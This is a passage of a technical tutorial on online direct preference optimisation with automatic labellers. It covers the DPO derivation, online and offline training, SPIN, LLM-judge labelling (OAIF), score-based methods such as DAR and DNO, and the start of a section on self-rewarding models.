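# Online Direct Preference Optimisation with Automatic Preference Labels

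## What is online DPO, and where does an automatic label enter it?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one labelled as better, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In the original method, all the comparisons exist before training begins. In online DPO, the model generates new responses during training, and a labeller (whatever decides which response in a pair is better) has to label them immediately.

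People are poorly suited to labelling for online DPO, mainly because it needs so many labels. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a visible change in a model's behaviour after about 2,000 training steps, or about 256,000 labelled pairs at a batch size of 128. Few teams of annotators could label that many pairs during a training run. The label therefore usually comes from another language model, a scoring model, a program that checks answers, or the model being trained.

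### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser"). The label records only the order of the two responses, so it doesn't show how much better the chosen one is or whether either is good.

To learn from bare orderings one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

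$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Only the gap counts: add ten to both scores and the prediction stays the same. (The model also rules out circular tastes, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Real groups of judges may well have them.)

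Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses this model in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. They then sample pairs of responses from the result, have people choose between them, and fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that gives a response a numerical score, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$. In the third stage they train the language model, now called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, to maximise

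$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses is from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is useful because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from, and because a policy with no penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

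The third stage is the difficult one because text generation is a series of discrete choices, so practitioners cannot differentiate the objective directly. They instead use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this requires holding four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two.

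### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the same objective and solved it on paper. Take a single prompt, flip the sign and divide by $\beta$. The task is now to find the policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

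Define a new distribution by weighting the reference model with the exponentiated reward,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where the partition function $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With this substitution the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$ at all. The first is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is $\pi^*$.

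As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses of a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it. The intractable sum is gone. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of two language models. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and asking that it make the recorded labels as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

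$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\rho_\theta(y)$, which is positive for responses that training has made more probable than under the reference model and negative for those it has made less probable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality, because two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy.

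Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues used. Suppose also that the log-ratio to the reference model is $+2$ for the chosen response, making it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and $-1$ for the rejected one, making it about 0.37 times as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The predicted probability of the recorded preference is $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.574 \approx 0.554$. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. The odds between the two responses have shifted about twentyfold, but the loss has fallen by only a fifth. With a small $\beta$, the policy can move far from the reference model before the loss flattens out.

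The gradient of the loss pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. It scales both pushes by $\beta$ and by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, the probability that the implicit reward gives to the order opposite to the label. In the example that weight is 0.426. If the labeller had reversed its preference, the weight would be 0.574 and the loss 0.854. Labels that contradict the policy therefore produce larger updates, whether they are useful corrections or mistakes. Removing the weight is not a good fix, because Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it.

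DPO was tested on models of up to six billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters comparing the two methods directly favoured DPO's summaries 58% of the time. DPO's lead was modest, but its procedure is much simpler. The paper leaves open whether a DPO policy could itself label responses to new prompts.

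### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

The DPO loss does not depend on where the pair of responses came from. It is computed the same way whether the policy generated them a second ago or another model generated them two years ago. This is why DPO works with old public datasets, but it also leaves open two decisions that writers often treat as one.

Training is offline if every pair has its label before the run starts, and online if a labeller marks new responses during the run. Separately, training is on-policy if the responses come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from any other model, including an earlier version of the policy.

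The literature doesn't treat these two distinctions consistently. Guo and colleagues include both conditions in their formal definition of online learning, which makes online methods on-policy more or less by definition, though they allow that a run mixing old and new data could be online and off-policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats on-policy versus off-policy as a further split among online methods. Keeping the two distinctions separate is more useful for DPO, because mixed cases occur. In the formal setting of *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), for example, each new pair contains one response from the current policy and one from some other sampling policy, and the pair gets a fresh label, so all of the data is online but half of it is off-policy. Conversely, a fixed dataset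 sampled from the starting model is on-policy only for the first update, which changes the weights and leaves the data slightly off-policy.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, study a range of settings between offline and online training. They keep one copy of the model for writing responses and another for training, and copy the trained weights across every $s$ updates. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline at $s=\infty$, where the weights are never copied after the start. Values in between give semi-online DPO, for which they tried 5, 10 and 100. At $s=10$ the writing copy is at most nine updates behind, so its responses are slightly out of date, but it can produce them in parallel until the weights are next copied. Iterative DPO is an older and slower version of the same idea, in which the model trains on a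 whole dataset of its responses before it writes the next dataset.

### Two distribution shifts

The original DPO recipe is to sample pairs of responses from the reference model, have people label them, and train on the labelled pairs, so it assumes that the data closely match the model. Rafailov and colleagues knew that most users would instead take a ready-made dataset written by another model. They advise those users to fine-tune first on the dataset's chosen responses, so that the reference model at least resembles the model that wrote them.

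Guo and colleagues separate the mismatch into two parts. The first exists before training because a different model generated the dataset. The second grows during training, as each update moves the policy further from its starting point and from the model that generated the dataset. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses narrows the first gap, but no fixed dataset can close the second because the policy keeps changing.

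They also measured the mismatch, using GPT-2 Large as the policy. They compared the log-probability it gives to summaries sampled from GPT-2-based models, whether chosen or rejected, with the log-probability it gives to summaries by PaLM 2-S, a much later Google model. The PaLM summaries were far less probable. This shows that the first kind of gap can be large, but it is weak evidence about typical cases, because the two models are years apart in quality. Length may also account for some of the difference, since a longer text gets a lower total log-probability whoever wrote it. The comparison doesn't measure the second, gradual shift.

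The DPO loss acts directly only on the responses in the dataset, so a policy that trains on another model's text gets feedback on sentences it would seldom write and none on the mistakes it actually makes. The loss also constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, so probability that leaves the rejected response need not go to the chosen one and can end up on text that no labeller has seen. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which DPO moved probability towards the high-reward responses in the data but still left the policy's output far from the reference model's. DPO's implicit reward also ranks unfamiliar responses less accurately than a separately trained reward model does, which matters for any method that derives labels from the implicit reward.

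Fresh responses deal with both gaps on the policy's side, and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that online methods generally do better than offline ones at equal KL distance from the starting model. However, a gap can remain on the labeller's side if a reward model is trained on one model's responses and then scores those of a policy that has since changed. This is the same mismatch that online training was meant to remove.

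### The training loop

For a single prompt, online DPO runs as follows.

1. Draw a prompt $x$ from a collection of prompts. No responses or labels need to come with it.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy. Guo and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.9, which leaves enough randomness for the two to differ.
3. Pass both responses to the labeller, which returns one as chosen and the other as rejected.
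4. Compute the DPO loss on this pair, with the reference model still frozen, and update the policy. Then draw the next prompt.

The automatic label enters only at step 3. The loss doesn't depend on how the labeller produces the label, so developers can swap labellers without changing the rest of the code. They can also replace the loss, as Guo and colleagues did when they ran the same loop with IPO and SLiC, two relatives of DPO. The loop above uses each pair for one update, whereas in the setting of *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* each new pair joins a growing dataset.

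Step 4 contains a simplification. In offline DPO, the policy's weights $\theta$ appear only in the loss. In the online loop, they also affect which responses are sampled, and therefore the label. The labelled pair is thus in principle a function of $\theta$, and a complete derivative would have to include that dependence. Ordinary backpropagation can't account for it, because sampling picks discrete tokens and labelling picks one of two responses. RLHF has the same problem with sampling and handles it with policy-gradient estimates, which are noisy enough that practitioners usually train another network, the value function, to reduce the noise.

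Guo and colleagues leave this dependence out of the gradient. Once a pair is labelled, they treat it as fixed text and differentiate only the loss. This applies a stop-gradient (an instruction to the software to treat a quantity as a constant) to both sampling and labelling. Each online step is then an ordinary DPO step on a dataset of one batch, and its gradient is exact and takes little compute. However, the gradient does not include how an update will change what the policy writes next, and that effect appears only when the next responses arrive. The stop-gradient also matters when the policy labels its own responses with a graded score. Without it, the loss could fall because the policy had changed its scores rather than its writing.

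### SPIN, a loop without a labeller

Step 3 is unnecessary if one response in each pair is known in advance to be better. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that works this way. SPIN starts from a dataset of prompts with human-written responses, of the kind used for supervised fine-tuning. The current model writes its own response to each prompt, and SPIN always labels the human response as chosen and the model's as rejected.

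Chen and colleagues use a logistic loss, which gives SPIN's training objective the same form as DPO's. The model from the previous round generates the rejected responses and also serves as the reference model. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes a training toolkit that implements SPIN this way, using the DPO loss and copying the trained weights into the reference model at the end of each round. SPIN is semi-online in the sense above, because one response in each pair comes from a recent policy and the other from an outside source.

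Chen and colleagues used 50,000 prompts to test it on a seven-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Over four rounds, the average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about one. Training longer in the first round didn't match the second round's score, so some of the gain came from the fresh responses. After two rounds, the model also scored higher on average than a related model trained with ordinary DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. The "human" responses came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, which weakens the claim that the method needs no stronger model.

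Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN training converges only when the model's distribution of responses equals that of the dataset. Chosen and rejected responses are then indistinguishable, so the pairs carry no information. Even before then, SPIN's fixed rule can mislabel individual pairs, because a model that writes about as well as its dataset will sometimes produce the better response, which SPIN still marks as rejected. To exceed the quality of its examples, a model needs a labeller that compares the two responses.

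### Kinds of labeller

Guo and colleagues discuss letting a policy label its own output, since a model may be better at choosing between two responses than at writing one. Their own method, online AI feedback (OAIF), instead uses a separate language model to choose. Liu and colleagues survey other online methods, including self-rewarding language models, in which the policy scores its own responses on a five-point scale, and D2PO, which uses new human labels to keep updating its labeller during training.

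Some tasks need no judgement of quality. Lanchantin and colleagues train on mathematics problems with known answers, and a program called Math-Verify compares the model's final answer with the reference, accepting equivalent forms such as 1/2 for 2/4. They draw the chosen response at random from the correct attempts and the rejected one from the incorrect attempts. They skip a problem if all attempts succeed or all fail, since no pair can be formed. Requests from ordinary users have no answer key, so they score responses to these with a fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

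Labellers differ in what a developer must have in hand before using them, and in whether they stay the same while the policy changes.

| Labeller | What it needs | Does it change during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate LLM judge (a language model that compares or scores responses) | A second language model to run, and a prompt that sets out the criteria | No, unless someone edits the prompt or replaces the model |
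| The policy as judge | A policy good enough to follow judging instructions; no second model | Yes, with every refresh of the policy |
| The policy's own probabilities | The policy's probabilities for both responses and, for the implicit reward, the reference model's; no judging prompt | Yes, as the policy moves away from the reference model |
| Judge that writes out its reasons (rationales) | A model able to argue for a verdict, and the computing time to generate the argument | Only if someone trains the judge as well |
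| Static reward model | A set of labelled pairs to train it on beforehand | No |
| Updated reward model | The same, plus a supply of new trusted labels during the run | Yes, at each retraining |
| Answer checker | A reference answer or a test for every prompt | No |

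## How does a separate language model label the pairs?

In online AI feedback (OAIF), Guo and colleagues' method, the separate language model follows written instructions, so it needs no training to label pairs. The quality of its labels therefore depends on how capable the model is, how developers word the instructions and how they read its answer.

### From two responses to one label

For summarisation, the prompt describes a good summary as a shorter text that keeps the essence of the original. It then defines four criteria: coherence, accuracy, coverage of the important information, and overall quality. Next, it gives the original post, two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and an instruction to output 1 or 2. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the next token should be one of the two digits.

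OAIF doesn't simply let the model write that digit. It reads the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that the model gives to "1" and "2", and converts them into a preference score with a softmax:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}.$$

If the labeller gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score for the first summary is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. Calculating this score requires access to the labeller's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

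The score also depends on which response the prompt shows first, so OAIF queries the labeller twice, once in each order, and averages the scores. Suppose response A scores 0.7 to response B's 0.3 when A comes first, and 0.4 to B's 0.6 when B comes first. A single query would favour whichever response came first. A's average is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55, so A becomes the chosen response.

A labeller would produce these numbers if it slightly favoured A, at 0.55, and added 0.15 to whichever response came first. Averaging the two orders cancels such a constant bonus exactly. It does not remove a bias towards the same response in both orders, such as a preference for longer text.

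The training step then discards the score. Pairs scored 0.55 and 0.99 both enter the loss as "A chosen, B rejected", so a near-tie counts as much as a clear win.

### Three losses for the same label

Guo and colleagues trained with DPO and with two related losses, identity policy optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three depend on the same quantity, the margin $h = \rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)$ between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses:

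$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max(0,\, 1-\beta h).$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but at a decreasing rate. The IPO loss is lowest at a margin of $1/(2\beta)$ and rises if the policy overshoots it. The SLiC loss falls at a constant rate until the margin reaches $1/\beta$, then stays flat.

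The worked example in the previous section had log-ratios of +2 and −1, so the margin $h$ is 3. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, which gives a loss of 0.554, and the update still widens the margin. For IPO, they used $\beta = 1$, which sets the target margin at 0.5. The loss is then 6.25, and the update narrows the margin. For SLiC, they used $\beta = 0.002$, which gives a loss of 0.994 that would reach zero only at a margin of 500. The three losses therefore differ greatly in how far they widen the margin for the same label.

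### Results against offline DPO and RLHF

In the main experiments, the policy was PaLM 2-XS and the labeller was PaLM 2-L, the smallest and largest of the three sizes that the team used from Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family. The three tasks were TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, and Helpfulness and Harmlessness, two sets of conversations from Anthropic. The online runs used only the prompts from these datasets, while offline DPO trained on the responses and human labels that came with them.

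PaLM 2-L agreed with the human label on 73% of TL;DR pairs, 69% of Helpfulness pairs and 70% of Harmlessness pairs. For automatic evaluation, the team used a different model, Gemini Pro, to reduce the risk of rewarding a policy that had only learned to match PaLM 2-L's preferences. Gemini Pro agreed with people about as often as PaLM 2-L did. For the main comparisons, three human raters scored responses from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

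| Loss and task | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Mean quality, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, TL;DR | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| DPO, Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| DPO, Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 / 3.57 |
| IPO, TL;DR | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| SLiC, TL;DR | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 / 3.23 |

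The human samples were probably small. The first row fits 91 comparisons exactly (58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses), though a multiple of 91 would too. Even with only 91 comparisons, a split of 58 wins to 7 losses is far too lopsided to be chance.

Raters also compared four methods at once on TL;DR. They preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6%, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) 3%. The rest were ties. RLAIF is RLHF with a reward model trained on a language model's labels instead of people's.

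With Gemini Pro as the judge on TL;DR, online DPO overtook offline DPO only after about 4,000 training steps, shortly after the offline policy's win rate had dropped sharply. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the fixed dataset.

In the comparison with offline DPO, the online policy both trains on its own fresh responses and gets its labels from PaLM 2-L instead of people. The result shows that the combination works, but not how much of the gain comes from the fresh responses. The comparison with RLAIF controls better for the source of the labels, since both methods use PaLM 2-L's preferences. Length is another possible explanation for the gain, because OAIF produced noticeably longer responses and raters often favour those. However, when the team sorted the TL;DR responses into six groups by length, online DPO had higher quality scores at similar lengths.

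### How good does the labeller have to be?

The team repeated the TL;DR experiment with smaller labellers and kept the policy at PaLM 2-XS. The table shows online DPO's win rate against each alternative, as judged by Gemini Pro.

| Labeller | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.80% | 41.30% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
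| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

Online DPO improved on the starting model with every labeller, but with either of the two smaller ones it did worse than offline DPO, which used stale responses and human labels. Fresh responses did not make up for a weak labeller, which is probably the most useful qualification to OAIF's main result. Human raters saw a narrower gap. They gave the policy trained with the XS labeller an average quality of 3.41, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF. In that run the labeller was the same size as the policy, which is close to having a model judge itself.

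A labeller can also be smaller than the policy. In a test on Helpfulness with PaLM 2-S as the policy, a model trained with labels from PaLM 2-XS beat the starting model 77.36% of the time and offline DPO 59.44% of the time. With PaLM 2-L as the labeller, the figures were 92.19% and 89.26%. Guo and colleagues argue that the weaker labeller succeeds for the same reason self-labelling does, because choosing between responses is easier than writing them. Gemini Pro was the only judge in this test, and no human raters checked its verdicts.

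### Changing the target by changing the prompt

The labeller follows a prompt, so developers can change what the policy learns by editing it. With a reward model, they would need new labels and more training.

Guo and colleagues first changed the labeller's instructions to fix a problem in early experiments, where the policy learned to continue the conversation by itself, adding a grateful reply from the user after its own answer. They added a sentence telling the labeller to count such continuations as unhelpful, and the behaviour stopped.

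They then tried to control response length on the Helpfulness task by changing the labeller's prompt. In one prompt, they told the labeller to prefer the shorter response when two were similar in quality. In another, they told it to choose the most helpful, honest and shortest response. Average length fell from about 120 tokens with the ordinary prompt to about 90 with the first of these and about 40 with the second.

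Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 with the milder prompt and 3.26 with the stricter one, compared with 3.19 for the starting model. The milder prompt kept about 60% of the improvement over the starting model, and the stricter one kept 8%. Some of that loss may reflect the raters' preference for longer answers. Still, a policy that follows the labeller's instructions this closely will also follow badly chosen ones.

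The paper states several limits. Its test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts, so the results don't show how the trained models handle unfamiliar requests. Nearly all the experiments used PaLM 2-XS as the policy. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so the labels could be less reliable for a stronger policy. The evidence is from 2024 and comes from small models that are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current labeller would achieve.

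### Language model or reward model?

Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with labels from the reward model they had trained for RLAIF. The resulting policy beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons against the version with PaLM 2-L as labeller. They attribute this to a fixed reward model becoming less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses the model was trained on. A simpler possibility is that the reward model, an imperfect copy of PaLM 2-L trained on its preferences, would have done worse even if the policy had never moved.

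*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports a later result that points the other way. A reward model and an LLM judge each ranked responses to 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Their rankings differed, and DPO did better on the data that the reward model had selected. The experiment was offline, so the reward model never had to rank responses from a changing policy.

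*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer labellers of both kinds in online DPO. The policies in the harmlessness experiments had 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The labeller that supplied the training labels also judged the trained policy against the starting model. The paper tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training damaged general ability.

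With GPT-5-mini as labeller and randomly selected pairs, the win rates were 85.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 85.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and 68.5% for Gemma-2B. Benchmark accuracy rose by less than half a point in each case. An older, weaker reward model built on DeBERTa gave win rates of 74% to 98% by its own scoring, but average accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points, with large differences between repeated runs. Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model with eight billion parameters, gave results much closer to those of GPT-5-mini, with win rates of 61% to 77% and accuracy gains of 0.2 to 1.2 points.

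The accuracy figures can be compared across labellers, but the win rates can't, because each labeller judged the model trained on its own labels. The accuracy figures suggest that the quality of the labeller matters more than whether it is a language model or a reward model. Oh et al. were studying how to select pairs and didn't run offline DPO for comparison, so their experiments don't retest OAIF's main claim with a current judge.

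### Asking for a score instead of a choice

A language model can also score each response with a number, as a reward model does. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is better than having it choose between two responses, because a binary choice discards how much better one response is and whether the two are about equal.

Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) uses ratings instead of preference pairs. The policy writes several responses to a prompt (four in the main experiments), and the labeller rates each one separately from 1 to 10. DAR subtracts the prompt's average rating from each response's rating to get its advantage $A$, then rescales the advantages across the batch. Training raises the probability of every response in proportion to a weight, which is larger for responses with a higher advantage.

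The weight comes from a derivation much like DPO's, but with two penalties. One, of strength $\alpha$, keeps the new policy near the frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other, of strength $\gamma$, keeps it near the policy $\pi_t$ that wrote the responses, so that no single update goes too far. The best policy under both penalties is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\gamma}}\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}}\; e^{A(x,y)/(\alpha+\gamma)}.$$

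The responses already come from $\pi_t$, so dividing by $\pi_t$ gives the weight that each needs in order to move the policy towards $\pi^*$:

$$w(x,y) = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\gamma}} e^{A(x,y)/(\alpha+\gamma)}.$$

The loss is $-w(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is supervised fine-tuning with each example weighted by $w(x,y)$. DAR caps the weight at 20 to prevent very large updates.

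Because of this cap, DAR in practice uses the ratings mostly to sort responses into above average, average and below average. The main experiments set $\alpha+\gamma$ to 0.05, so a response reaches the cap of 20 once its rescaled advantage passes about 0.15, because $e^{0.15/0.05} \approx 20$. If a batch consists of four responses rated 8, 6, 6 and 4, their rescaled advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. At the first update, when $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are still the same, the responses' weights are 20, 1, 1 and practically zero. Ratings of 10, 6, 6 and 2 would give the same weights, although the gaps between them are twice as large.

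Agreement with people is another reason to use scores. He and colleagues compared scores and direct choices from ten language models on the same three tasks as OAIF, counting the response with the higher score as the preferred one. Scores matched the human label more often in every comparison, but the margin varied widely. GPT-4's scores matched the human label 73.81% of the time on Helpfulness and 79.08% on Harmlessness, compared with 73.67% and 55.64% for its direct choices. On TL;DR, Llama-3.1-405B's scores matched 79.32% of the time and its direct choices 72.76%.

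This comparison is somewhat unfair to OAIF. He and colleagues read each choice from the model's written text, measured accuracy separately in the two orders, and averaged the two accuracies. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the written verdicts would be A and then B, so one would be right and one wrong. OAIF averages the probabilities first and arrives at A. The difference could be large for some models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with people on 27.53% of TL;DR pairs when the human favourite came first, and on 93.80% when it came second. How equal ratings are handled also matters, because leaving out tied pairs would exclude some of the hardest cases when measuring the accuracy of ratings.

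For the training comparison, Qwen2-72B-Instruct labelled the pairs and Qwen2-7B was the policy. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo chose the output of each method's best checkpoint over the reference model's, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Labels | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Human choices | 67.17% | 81.34% | 77.91% |
| Online DPO (OAIF) | Model's choices | 78.47% | 89.77% | 83.55% |
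| RLOO, a simple reinforcement-learning method | Model's scores | 80.23% | 88.33% | 84.59% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of four responses | Model's scores | 98.07% | 88.26% | 84.37% |
| DAR | Model's scores | 98.27% | 92.67% | 85.84% |

In the first two rows, online DPO beat offline DPO on all three tasks, which repeats OAIF's central finding with another family of models. DAR beat online DPO by 20 points on TL;DR and by two or three points on the other tasks. He and colleagues also report that the reinforcement-learning methods, which used scores as labels, needed three to five times fewer labels than online DPO and related methods, which used choices.

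I doubt that the numbers themselves explain DAR's lead.

RLOO received the same kind of scores and performed about as well as online DPO. Fine-tuning on the best of four responses uses the scores only to pick the top one, and it nearly matched DAR on TL;DR. The training algorithm and choosing from four responses instead of two seem at least as important as the scores. Length may contribute on TL;DR, where DAR's summaries averaged 250 characters and online DPO's averaged 207, but not on Helpfulness, where DAR's responses were a little over half as long as online DPO's.

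### Labelling in batches with a stronger model

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also uses a language model's ratings, but turns them back into pairs for DPO. Because the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent circular preferences, DNO defines a response's reward as its expected win rate against the current policy's own responses. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game.

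Computing that win rate exactly would take too many comparisons, so the practical version approximates it with ratings. This version works in large batches, which makes it semi-online. GPT-4 rates several of the policy's responses alongside one it wrote itself, and the method keeps only pairs with a clear gap between the ratings. Training a seven-billion-parameter model this way raised its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark that adjusts for response length.

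Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each of three rounds, the policy writes five responses to every prompt, and GPT-4o rates these and its own answer from 0 to 6 in a single query. The chosen response must score at least 5, and the rejected one must score at least two points lower. A one-point gap is enough when the policy's response beats GPT-4o's, to offset GPT-4o's tendency to rate its own answers highly. The policy then trains with the DPO loss on these pairs and some from earlier rounds, and the updated policy becomes the next reference model.

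The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. When larger open-weight models from the same families did the rating, the gains were 62% and 82% as large, respectively. The rating step therefore does not require a proprietary labeller, although the team had no record of which model wrote the extra answers in those runs.

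These gains should be treated with caution because GPT-4o was the labeller, the opponent and the final judge, so some of the improvement may be a growing resemblance to GPT-4o. Mistral's responses also became more than five times as long. Each configuration ran only once, and the experiments took place in 2024, although the paper is dated later.

In DNO, the stronger model also writes answers that the policy can train on directly. In a separate set of Llama runs, Tsai and colleagues removed those answers but kept the model's ratings. The length-adjusted win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, so on that measure the labels alone account for less than half of the full method's gain over the untrained model. The unadjusted rate fell by less than a point.

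## Can the model being trained judge its own responses?

Guo and colleagues showed experimentally that a labeller no larger than the policy can still be useful, so the policy itself might be able to do the labelling, without a second model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a full training method on this idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The policy writes responses, scores them, and trains on the resulting pairs.

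### How self-rewarding works

The method starts with a pretrained model (Llama 2 70B in the experiments) and trains it on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. The model learns to answer from 3,200 prompts with top-ranked human responses. It learns to judge from 1,630 examples that each contain a prompt, a response and scoring instructions, for which it must output a short justification followed by a score out of five.

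Open Assistant has rankings but no written justifications or scores. Yuan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model on the answering examples alone and had it write the evaluations. They kept the evaluations whose scores put the responses in the same order as the human rankings. They also threw out some evaluations that gave a 4, because that score was so common.

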